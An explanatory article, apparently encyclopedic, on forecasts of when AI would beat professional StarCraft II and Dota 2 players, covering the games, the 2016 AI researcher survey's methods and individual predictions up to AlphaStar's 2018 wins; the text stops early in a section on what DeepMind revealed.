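# Forecasts of AI beating professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2

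## The two games and what it means to forecast a win

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive video games with full-time professional players. Blizzard Entertainment published StarCraft II in 2010, and Valve published Dota 2 in 2013. From about 2015, AI researchers, survey respondents and users of forecasting websites predicted when a computer program would beat top human players at one game or the other. AlphaStar, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat professionals at StarCraft II in December 2018, in matches that DeepMind announced the following month. OpenAI Five, from the AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, the team OG, in April 2019. It is not always clear whether these wins fulfilled the forecasts, because players and researchers argued over the conditions of both sets of matches, and a forecast can easily leave those conditions vague.

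### A StarCraft II match

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build economies and command armies without taking turns. Competitive matches are usually one-on-one and consist of a short series of games. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different plans. Most professionals specialize in one race.

*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which both players start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings that produce fighting units, and technology that unlocks better units. Eventually the armies fight, and a player who loses every building loses the game. A game can last anywhere from a few minutes to an hour.

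Much of the strategy lies in how players spend their resources. Workers eventually bring in more than they use but cannot hold off an army now, so a player who invests heavily in the economy is open to an early attack. A player who prepares for that attack is safe from it, but falls behind if it never comes. No single strategy is best, which is why DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors. Players also cannot easily see what their opponent has chosen, because a "fog of war" covers every part of the map where they have no units or buildings. To find out, they have to send a unit to look, which they call scouting. Even the visible part of the map does not fit on the screen, so players move a camera around it and watch a coarse miniature of the whole map in the corner.

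Players divide the skill into macro, which means managing the economy and the long-range plan, and micro, which means finely controlling individual units in battle, such as pulling a wounded unit back before it dies. Good micro can win a fight against a larger army, and fast hands help.

### A Dota 2 match

Dota 2 is a MOBA (multiplayer online battle arena), a team battle game in which each player controls one character. OpenAI's papers classify it as a real-time strategy game, so a forecast about real-time strategy games may include Dota 2.

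In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward the enemy base throughout the game. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy characters. They spend the gold on items, and the experience improves their characters' abilities. A character that struggles against one creep at the start can often kill several with a single stroke by the end. As in StarCraft, each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. An evenly matched game lasts about 45 minutes.

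Dota 2's characters are called heroes, and there were 117 when Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) described OpenAI Five in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Before a professional match, the teams take turns choosing their heroes in a phase called the draft. Heroes strengthen and counter one another in complicated ways, so a team can put itself at a serious disadvantage before play begins. Two teams choosing from 117 heroes can form roughly 22 quadrillion different match-ups. With the 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported, the number is about five million.

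### Why these games came after Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go had been the hard board game that computers had yet to master after chess, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that interest in video games as AI tests jumped after they mastered it. Unlike Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 hide much of the position from players and keep going while they think. Dota 2 also requires five players with different abilities to act as a team.

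The games are also long and offer many choices at each step. Berner and colleagues write that a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, while OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions in one game of Dota 2. A chess player has around 35 legal moves each turn and a Go player around 250. OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at each decision, depending on the hero.

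Comparable figures for StarCraft need some care. Canaan and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^50 possible actions at each step, DeepMind gave 10^26 for AlphaStar, and the interface that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017 had about 10^8. These figures span 42 orders of magnitude mostly because the count depends on how a program connects to the game and what counts as one action. Even the smallest is too large for a program to check every possibility. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on StarCraft programs, gave a better account of the game's attraction in Kahn (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*, saying that it is hard "in multiple ways at once", whereas earlier AI systems usually had to cope with one difficulty at a time.

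The games also had practical advantages for researchers. Both have large audiences and many skilled players to compete against. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019) notes that Dota 2 runs on Linux and has a programming interface. Blizzard opened StarCraft II to researchers and released a large set of recorded human games. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since even amateurs could defeat the best StarCraft programs in 2017, according to Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues.

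### How the programs learned

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions in the game and at some point receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. For AlphaStar, the basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. When thousands of actions end in a single −1, it is hard to tell which of them was the mistake. OpenAI eased this problem by adding small rewards during the game, for instance for gaining gold, and a penalty for the death of a hero.

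Designers must also decide how much a distant reward should count. The standard method multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. OpenAI (2018) gave a final factor of 0.9997 when it announced OpenAI Five. At 7.5 decisions per second, that makes a reward five minutes away worth half as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.998, a reward only 46 seconds away is worth half as much, so training does little to reward preparation for the late game.

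Imitation starts from recorded human games. The program gets the situation a player faced and learns to predict what the player did next. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the full account of AlphaStar by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that a version trained on imitation alone ranked above 84 percent of human players. Imitation also avoids a problem with pure trial and error. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will handle aircraft badly at first and do worse with them, so it may never learn that aircraft are good.

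In self-play, a program improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is always about the right strength, and games require only computer time. OpenAI Five learned this way from a random start, and its heroes at first wandered aimlessly around the map. But if strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through them indefinitely, forgetting what it learned earlier. To counter this, OpenAI played a fifth of the training games against older versions. DeepMind went further and trained exploiter agents to find and use the main agent's weaknesses. Neither method guarantees that training will uncover every trick a human might try.

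### Speed, rank and the word "professional"

Actions per minute, or APM, is the rate at which a player issues commands. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues give a human range of about 30 to 300 in StarCraft II, with professionals often spiking above 500. The raw count overstates how much people do, because players repeat clicks and flick between groups of units without ordering anything new. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts describes playing against the built-in computer opponent with deliberate pointless clicking. Korzekwa averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in a normal game, and did about equally well in both. Effective APM excludes repeated and pointless commands and is the fairer measure, though software has trouble identifying which commands were pointless.

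Issuing commands faster helps a player more in StarCraft than in Dota 2. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan pointed out in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that a StarCraft player directs an entire army and can always use one more command, while a Dota player controls one hero, which limits what extra actions can achieve. In Dota, reaction time is the more important measure of speed.

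As for strength, most StarCraft II players meet on the ladder, a public online ranking that pairs people of similar ability. Each has a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The ladder has seven leagues. Master, the second highest, takes in the top 2 percent or so, and Grandmaster is for the top 200 in each region. Blizzard's model turns a gap in rating into a chance of winning:

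P(win) = Φ((r − s) / 568)

Here r and s are the two players' ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal ratings give each player a 50 percent chance of winning. A 200-point lead gives the higher-rated player about a 64 percent chance, and a 568-point lead gives 84 percent.

The formula shows how widely skill varies even among strong players. In 2019, a rating of 3,500 put a player in the top 22 percent. The professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch was rated about 6,336, and the model gives the 3,500 player practically no chance against him. TLO was himself well below the best players. A poster in *Serral is 56-0 on EU* (2024), a thread on Blizzard's forum, listed Serral, the 2018 world champion, at 7,119 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, another professional who had faced AlphaStar, at 6,307. That gap of 812 points gives Serral a 92 percent chance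 of winning any one game, though the poster brought it up because MaNa had recently beaten him. A skilled ladder player, a professional and a champion are therefore quite different opponents, and an article that calls all of them "experts" leaves out most of the information about how strong the opponent is.

"Professional" describes a job more than a measured skill level. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, a study of skill learning in StarCraft 2, describes professionals as people who practice six to nine hours a day, six days a week, often with a decade or more of experience in the genre. Dota 2 has its own MMR, on a scale unrelated to StarCraft's. OpenAI placed an MMR of 2,500 at the 46th percentile, 4,200 at the 93rd, and a semi-professional team at 5,500, the 99th. The five players who met OpenAI Five in an August 2018 exhibition were in the 99.95th percentile, and four of them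 had played professionally, according to OpenAI (2018). The full-time teams that compete for the world title were stronger still. Five strong players also do not make a strong team if they have never practiced together.

### What a forecast has to settle

Resolving a forecast means deciding whether the event happened, and that decision is only as good as the forecast's wording. In 2017 David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran a leading competition for StarCraft programs, guessed in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* that it would be five years before a program could beat a human. The forecast didn't specify how good the human had to be. Korzekwa (2020) estimates that programs that beat a newcomer have probably been possible since the original StarCraft came out in 1998, so read literally, the forecast had come true nearly two decades before Churchill made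 it. He obviously meant a much better player, but a scorer has to decide how much better. In June 2018 OpenAI said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, with a limited set of heroes as the only restriction. This was more a goal than a prediction, and OpenAI warned that it might fail, but it specified the opponent, the rules and the date, so anyone could check whether it was met.

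How often the program has to win also matters. At the same 812-point gap, if games are independent, the weaker player wins a single game about 8 percent of the time but a best-of-five series only about once in 250 attempts. A forecast that a program will beat a champion once therefore predicts a much easier feat than a forecast that it will win a series. The date of a win can also cause problems. DeepMind kept AlphaStar's first wins secret for over a month, until after the end of the calendar year, so a question about 2018 could have closed before the result was public.

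Four conditions come up in nearly every argument about these matches. One is the opponent's strength, including whether a StarCraft professional is playing their main race and whether a Dota team is a real team.

It also matters how much of the game the match allows. A developer can restrict the heroes, the map or the race, or remove features it has not yet programmed its AI to handle. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2018 that some of what it excluded was central to professional play. Whether a restricted match still counts as Dota 2 is partly a matter of taste, but it clearly does not satisfy a forecast that specifies the full game.

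The most heated disputes have been about the program's speed and how much of the game it can see. AlphaStar at first used a raw interface, which supplied lists of units and their properties instead of an image of the screen, and it could see everything visible on the map at once. A camera restriction limits a program to details from the part of the map it is currently viewing. The 2016 survey of AI researchers went further, specifying a program that receives only video of the screen. Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would need an opponent equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and they are probably right. But they are arguing against inferring human-level intelligence from a win. A forecast of a win doesn't require a completely fair contest, as long as it states which advantages the program is allowed.

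Finally, people may learn to beat the program. A professional who first meets it in a showcase match, a public match on terms agreed with the developer, has had no chance to study it, and StarCraft players have long found odd maneuvers that break computer opponents. Berner and colleagues write that one win over the champions does not prove the program can handle everything the wider community might try. The full AlphaStar paper acknowledges that its anonymous ladder games did not directly measure how the program would fare against people who played it repeatedly. A forecast of a first win can therefore resolve on the night of the match, but a forecast that AI will play better than the best humans cannot resolve until those humans have had time to practice against it.

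## The StarCraft question in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, several hundred machine learning researchers answered a survey about AI. Most of the questions concerned AI in general, but in one part they estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, including beating the best StarCraft II players. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 2022, six years after the survey, as the year by which AI would have an even chance of doing so. That estimate is based on answers from 24 people, split evenly between two wordings of the question.

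### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML in 2015, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 percent) responded between May 3 and June 28. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of replies from people with strong views about AI's future.

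Four in five researchers did not respond, so those who did could have been unusual. Grace and colleagues compared the respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents. The respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, against 4,500), but the team considered these differences small. The team also found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. This makes it less likely that the differences skewed the forecasts, although the team did not repeat the check for StarCraft.

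The small number of StarCraft answers is a bigger weakness. Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 tasks. If all 352 had answered all four, each task would have had about 44 answers. StarCraft had 24, the fewest of any task, while the task with the most had 52. The respondents were also experts in machine learning, not necessarily in StarCraft, and the team did not ask whether they knew the game. The team estimated that the whole survey would take 12 minutes, so it did not expect anyone to research the answer.

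### What the task required

The task was to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The full wording, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), also included reasons the game is hard, such as hidden information and the need to plan far ahead.

The task required a program to be as good as the world's best players, so beating an ordinary professional would not be enough. It also specified a win rate, which implies more than one game, so a single upset would not count.

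The video condition rules out a raw interface. The program has to recognize the units in the picture and move the camera, which makes the match fairer to the human players and the program considerably harder to develop.

The question also set no limit on how many games the program could play in training or how fast it could issue commands, so a program with superhuman micro could qualify. It did not specify whether the program had to play all three races or whether the human players could practice against it first.

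Respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition separates technical progress from companies' priorities, but it makes the forecast harder to check. A demonstration proves that the task is feasible, and may show that it was already feasible some months earlier, when the lab began work. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the task isn't feasible, because a capable lab may have spent its money on something else. Levermore (2023), who later scored the survey's 32 tasks, changed the verdict on StarCraft after a reader responded with further sources.

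### Two ways of asking, two sets of answers

The survey team asked each respondent about dates in one of two ways. Some gave the number of years until the task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

For StarCraft, respondents who answered in years gave medians of 2, 5 and 10 years. Those who answered in probabilities gave medians of 70, 90 and 99 percent, according to AI Impacts.

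The two sets of answers can be compared at ten years, or mid-2026. Respondents who gave years thought the task would have a 90 percent chance of being feasible by then, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 70 percent. Different people answered the two versions, but the team assigned the versions at random, so with enough respondents the two figures should have been about the same.

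Chance could account for some of the gap in groups this small, but probably not all of it, because the same pattern appears throughout the survey. Five other tasks also had a median of ten years for a 90 percent chance: phone banking, folding laundry, sorting long lists of numbers, answering factual questions, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice. Among respondents who instead gave a probability for ten years, the medians for these tasks were between 40 and 55 percent. StarCraft's gap of 20 points was the smallest of the six. The pattern also held for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years put a 50 percent chance of it 40 years away, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at 30 percent.

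It is unclear why this happens. Being asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may lead people to think in decades, whereas a blank space lets them write any number, such as "2". Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version produces more accurate forecasts, so they treated both equally.

The gap may be larger than AI Impacts' figures suggest. Zhang later led a follow-up survey, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) tabulated the 2016 answers again in *Forecasting AI Progress*, with 12 people in each StarCraft group. The years were the same (2, 5 and 10), but the median probabilities were 55, 85 and 97 percent instead of 70, 90 and 99. Neither publication explains the difference. A single respondent could account for it, because the median of 12 answers is the midpoint of the sixth and seventh, and a thirteenth answer can move it a long way if those two are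 far apart.

The individual answers varied widely, so the median does not reflect a consensus among researchers. Zhang and colleagues report that estimates of when the task would have an even chance of being feasible ranged from 2 to 60 years, with the middle half between 4 and 8.5. Among respondents who gave probabilities, one thought there was a 5 percent chance that the task would be feasible within ten years, and at least one was certain that it would be.

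### How the answers became "six years"

Neither group's medians include the published figure of six years. To get it, the team first turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability that the task would be feasible by any given time. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at 0 and rises toward 1:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years from the survey, k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent, the team chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. This put the answers to both versions of the question into the same form.

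For a person who gave the median answers of 2, 5 and 10 years, a curve with k = 3 and θ = 1.87 fits almost perfectly, reaching 10 percent after 2.1 years, 50 percent after 5 and 90 percent just before 10. For a person who gave the median answers of 70, 90 and 99 percent, a curve with k = 1 and θ = 8.3 fits well, giving 70, 91 and 99.8 percent.

The second curve crosses 50 percent after about 5.8 years, close to the first curve's 5. The two typical respondents differed much more on how long the task might take if things went badly. Under the first curve, the chance that the task is still infeasible after 20 years is about 0.2 percent, while the second respondent's own answer implied 10 percent.

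The agreement about the even-chance date needs some caution, though. People who gave probabilities gave none for any time before ten years, so the 5.8-year figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve. It also depends on which table is right, since a curve fitted to the lower probabilities that Zhang and colleagues report crosses 50 percent after nearly nine years.

The team then averaged the 24 respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. The published figure of six years is when this average reached 50 percent. AI Impacts cautions that "median" in the paper refers to this date, which readers can easily mistake for the middle respondent's answer.

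People with extreme views strongly affect an average like this. Each of the 24 respondents contributes up to about four percentage points, and someone who expects the task to take 60 years contributes almost nothing for the first few decades. A few such people can keep the average well below 100 percent long past the date by which most respondents are nearly certain the task will be done.

Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers in two ways and got different forecasts. With the original method, the StarCraft curve reaches 25 percent in late 2018, 50 percent in mid-2022 and 75 percent in 2033. Their preferred method draws one curve from the median k and the median θ across respondents, which limits the influence of outliers. That curve reaches 25 percent in mid-2020, 50 percent in early 2023 and 75 percent in 2027.

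The even-chance date therefore moves by less than a year, while the 75 percent date moves by about six years. By contrast, for the task of beating professional game testers at all Atari games, the same change of method moves the even-chance date from 2025 to 2033. "About 2022 or 2023" is a fair summary of what the StarCraft respondents expected, but the survey is a much less reliable guide to how confident they were.

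### StarCraft and the other game tasks

Only three of the survey's 32 tasks had forecasts shorter than StarCraft's six years: Angry Birds, poker and folding laundry. The table compares StarCraft with the other game-playing tasks. The years and probabilities are the medians from AI Impacts, and the last column is the combined estimate from Grace and colleagues.

| Task | Respondents | Years to 10 / 50 / 90% | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Combined estimate |
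|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 39 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90 / 95 / 99% | 3 years |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 70 / 90 / 99% | 3.6 years |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 24 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70 / 90 / 99% | 6 years |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 33 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40 / 75 / 95% | 6.6 years |
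| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50 / 60 / 92.5% | 8.8 years |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | 44 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25 / 50 / 80% | 12.4 years |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | 42 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10 / 25 / 60% | 17.6 years |

Respondents expected AI to master StarCraft before a collection of much simpler Atari games. A lab working on StarCraft could design its whole system for one game, while the Atari task covered every game in the collection and did not allow any game-specific knowledge. One difficult Atari game could therefore delay success on the whole task. The survey gave the example of Frostbite, which requires planning toward intermediate goals and had been difficult for earlier programs.

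Respondents also forecast when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, but without that limit. The questionnaire included estimates that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played 100 million against itself, or 2,000 times as many. Respondents expected the Go task to take nearly three times as long as beating the StarCraft champions with unlimited practice.

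Respondents also gave a late date for learning an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, even though the program only had to play like a beginner. They seemed to think that learning from little experience was the hard problem, and that enough computer-generated experience would probably solve StarCraft. However, small differences in the table mean little because different people answered each question. With 24 and 33 respondents, the results are not enough to conclude that researchers considered StarCraft easier than the 20-minute Atari task.

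Dota 2 is absent from the table because the survey's 32 tasks did not include it or any other MOBA, as shown in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The survey therefore has no forecast to compare with OpenAI Five's results, although researchers at a 2018 conference did answer a question about Dota 2.

### The question in later surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran their follow-up in September and October 2019, with a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 for people who had missed some questions because of a technical error. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them. They kept 18 of the 2016 tasks and added several new ones but left out StarCraft, so the tables comparing the two years give StarCraft dates only for 2016.

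Zhang and colleagues explain that they dropped poker because a program had already beaten top players. They give no reason for dropping StarCraft. AlphaStar's first wins over professionals were public by then, which may have made the question less interesting. But Zhang and colleagues did not consider it settled, and wrote in 2022 that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players.

They also contacted the original 352 respondents again, and 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. The tables for this group contain no StarCraft forecasts either, so they don't show how individual researchers changed their minds after seeing AlphaStar.

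Even if the 2019 survey had kept the StarCraft task, its answers would not have been directly comparable with those from 2016. It replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so that anyone could tell whether a forecast had come true. This is a stricter test, because a lab has to do the work and announce it. The 2019 survey also asked for probabilities at 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, which would have been much more useful for a task that respondents expected within about six years.

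The closest new question was about speedruns, in which players try to finish a game as quickly as possible. Respondents gave an even chance that AI would surpass people at speedruns of open-world games such as Minecraft by 2025. They also moved their even-chance date for the full set of Atari games earlier, from 2033 to 2024 by the authors' preferred method. Researchers had therefore become more optimistic about the Atari games since 2016, but this is a poor substitute for a new StarCraft forecast.

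AI Impacts reused almost all of the 2016 questions unchanged in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran between June and August 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes most questions in the next survey, run in October 2023, as identical to the earlier ones. The StarCraft task probably stayed on the list, but the question meant something different by then. Respondents in 2016 were predicting whether a program could reach the level of the best professionals at all. Anyone answering after 2019 could know how close AlphaStar had come, and mainly had to judge what more the video condition and the words "best human players" required.

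## StarCraft forecasts by individuals and by Metaculus before 2019

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey were anonymous and gave dates without reasons. A few people also published StarCraft forecasts under their own names, and so did users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. The survey question was about beating the best players half the time from video of the screen. Most of the other forecasts were about an easier feat, and for several of them a single win over one professional would probably have been enough.

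AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa in December 2018 came earlier than most of these forecasters expected. They relied mainly on the record of existing StarCraft programs, which worked very differently from AlphaStar.

### From Atari to StarCraft

In February 2015 DeepMind presented a program that had learned to play Atari games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) compared its task to that of a person who can see the screen and the score and use the controls, but has never learned how a ball bounces. Also in February, the computer scientist Zachary Mason predicted that DeepMind's research "leads to StarCraft in five or ten years", which would mean 2020 or 2025.

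The origin of this remark is unclear. One citation for it is a *Guardian* story about Google's purchase of DeepMind, but that story appeared in January 2014, a year before Mason's forecast. It is also unclear whether Mason meant a program that plays StarCraft competently or one that beats professionals, and the remark includes no probability.

The timing, though, suggests the reasoning was that if a program could learn Breakout from the screen and the score, a stronger version of the same method might eventually learn a much harder game. DeepMind's thinking was similar. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had called StarCraft "the next step up" from games like Go as early as 2011.

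### How good the bots were

During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Weber (2016) wrote in *DeepMind Challenges for StarCraft* that nobody had yet built an expert-level program for the original StarCraft. The best programs were rated D+, near the bottom of the scale on ICCup, a ladder for human players.

Most of these bots came from annual contests that began in 2010, where universities and hobbyists entered programs to play the original game against one another. According to Scientific American, most of the bots relied on hard-coded rules instead of neural networks that learn. The programmer of a rule-based bot decides in advance what it should build, when it should attack and how it should respond to particular enemy units. The bot can carry out these instructions very quickly, but it has no good response to situations the programmer didn't foresee.

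The contests were also a poor guide to how bots would do against people. Kim and Dey (2018) note that the contests ranked bots by their wins over other bots. A bot could therefore take first place because its rules happened to work well against other bots' rules. One of the contests, AIIDE, often had its winner play a skilled amateur, which provided a rough check. David Churchill, who had run AIIDE for six years, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that the bots played at a "low amateur" level and had never beaten a proficient human.

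### Brundage's even odds

At the start of 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published about a dozen AI forecasts, each with a confidence level, including two about StarCraft. Brundage gave a 60 percent chance that one of the top three bots in that year's contest would use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Brundage also gave a 50 percent chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018.

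The first forecast was based on early results from researchers in Alberta, which suggested that deep learning could help with StarCraft even though it had played little part in the contests. For the second, Brundage thought a win might come from a combination of reinforcement learning, better hardware, more researchers and progress in hierarchical learning, in which a program learns to break a long task into smaller ones, but also found it plausible that a win would need big breakthroughs that were still a long way off.

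Brundage described the post's forecasts as a mixture of some that had taken a lot of thought and others that had taken a few minutes. Brundage included the StarCraft match partly because it made a more interesting prediction than some of the others, but did not know how best to define success, since such a match could take many forms. The forecast does not specify the professional's rank, the number of games or the program's speed. It also doesn't specify whether the match would use the original StarCraft, as the contest in the neighboring forecast did, or StarCraft II, which DeepMind was working with.

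Brundage had much better evidence for the Atari forecasts than for StarCraft. Researchers had published scores for dozens of Atari games on a common scale, so Brundage could plot the best results and extend the line. StarCraft had no comparable series. Extending the bots' record against humans would have suggested a long wait, because in seven years of contests the bots had not got past the amateur level. To reach 50 percent by the end of 2018, Brundage had to assume that a different kind of program would soon replace those bots.

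Brundage's forecast was bold for the time. Among the 2016 survey respondents who answered in years, the median answer gave a 10 percent chance that AI could beat the best StarCraft players within two years, or by mid-2018. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks, since beating any professional is easier than beating the best players in the world. Even so, Brundage expected an early win to surprise him less than it would some other people.

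*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) counts the deep-learning forecast as false because the slides describing the contest results mentioned deep learning for the fourth-placed bot but not for the top three. Brundage could have judged it more generously, because the original wording didn't make clear whether the contest was the test or only one possible sign of progress, and deep learning had done well that year on smaller tasks within StarCraft.

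The forecast was probably a year early. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reports that the winner of the 2018 AIIDE contest, SAIDA, was still a scripted bot. Its developers at Samsung had coded it to choose a strategy based on what its opponent was doing, and the learning version they were developing wasn't ready in time. Facebook's team finished second and a Chinese group third, both with newer machine-learning techniques. The Chinese group had needed only six weeks because it adapted existing code.

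### Churchill's five years

Churchill was probably better placed than anyone outside DeepMind to forecast AI progress at StarCraft, because he had watched the bots for years and had advised DeepMind on its StarCraft tools. He gave two estimates in 2017. The better-known one is his five-year guess in WIRED that August, in which he did not specify how strong a human the bot had to beat.

Churchill had given his other estimate to MIT Technology Review some months earlier. Asked when a bot could trounce a professional such as Byun Hyun Woo or Lee Jaedong, he answered five to ten years. He was presumably thinking of a similar opponent in August. If so, he expected a win over a professional in about 2022, and perhaps as late as 2027.

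His estimate fitted the evidence from the contests, where the bots were mediocre and mostly followed tactics their designers had written. DeepMind's first experiments with StarCraft II data, published that August, also left its software far from mastering the game. The DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals told WIRED that the game would require new ideas about planning, memory and uncertainty.

The magazine itself expected that training existing algorithms to copy human games would not be enough. It was right about professional play, but the version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that learned only by imitation still outranked most human players and was much better than the "low amateur" bots that Churchill described.

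In interviews with MIT Technology Review, Byun, the 2016 world champion, did not expect AI to beat a professional in his lifetime. Lee, a professional who had recently retired, thought that a tireless and much faster program might.

Churchill gave the same warning with both estimates. He told MIT Technology Review that a month before AlphaGo appeared, most Go experts would also have said that a program was five to ten years from beating the world champion. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on the current level of play. Go programs had improved gradually until a well-funded laboratory tried a different method, and the earlier trend was then almost useless for forecasting. The same could happen in StarCraft, where DeepMind had announced a partnership with Blizzard in November 2016 and Facebook and the Chinese company Alibaba were also doing research. Churchill clearly saw this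 possibility but kept to five years or more, and AlphaStar beat MaNa 16 months after the WIRED article.

### Song Byung-gu against four bots

On October 31, 2017, Sejong University in Seoul held a contest that *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* (Kim and Lee, 2017) called the first between AI systems and professional players. Song Byung-gu, a 29-year-old professional who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007, beat all four bots, playing one game against each.

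Song's opponents included some of the strongest bots available. Lee (2017), in *AI still has long way to go*, lists Sejong's own MJ bot, the Norwegian TSCMOO, Facebook's CherryPi and the Australian ZZZKBot, which he describes as the AI world champion. MJ bot lasted about ten minutes, partly because Song was nervous at first, and the others each lasted less than six.

Tyson (2017) reports that the Norwegian bot reached 19,000 actions per minute (APM), while professionals manage a few hundred. The bot's effective APM was probably much lower, but it still had an enormous speed advantage over Song and lost within minutes. Speed helps little when a program sends its army to the wrong place. The result is relevant to the later arguments about AlphaStar because it shows that superhuman speed alone was not enough to beat a professional.

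Song thought the bots made poor decisions in combat and played in rigid, stereotyped ways. MJ bot impressed him more than he had expected, because it prepared for his attacks and formed up its army systematically. Kim Kyung-joong, who led its development team, had expected it to lose. He told Lee that MJ bot followed scripts and could not make its own decisions during a game, unlike AlphaGo, which had taught itself. The team had tested it against 20 human players before the match, and it had lost most of those games too.

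Song's forecast was more aggressive than Churchill's, even though he had won easily. He pointed out that only a few companies and research groups were working seriously on StarCraft. If Google, Facebook and others put more people on the problem, he told Lee, humans might start losing in less than three to four years, which would mean by late 2020 or 2021.

Some readers commenting on the match under Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* made the same argument less cautiously. One predicted that AI would completely dominate human players by November 27, 2020. Another thought that the team behind AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go entirely through self-play, would need a couple of months at most. Anonymous comments deserve little weight as forecasts, since nobody holds their writers to them. But these readers had noticed that DeepMind had not entered a program,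 which was the main problem with the evidence from Seoul.

A skeptic could reasonably have replied that a large company's involvement did not guarantee quick progress, since Facebook's bot, CherryPi, had lost as quickly as the others. The skeptic could also have pointed to the 2018 AIIDE contest, which a scripted bot won. Churchill told MIT Technology Review after the contest that bots could beat some amateurs, but "we aren't even close" to expert level. He was right about the bots in his contest, but before the end of the year DeepMind had a program that could beat professionals.

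### What DeepMind revealed

DeepMind gave forecasters little reason to expect a win in 2018. In 2017 it declined to tell MIT Technology Review whether it planned a match, and said it was focusing on releasing its research tools.

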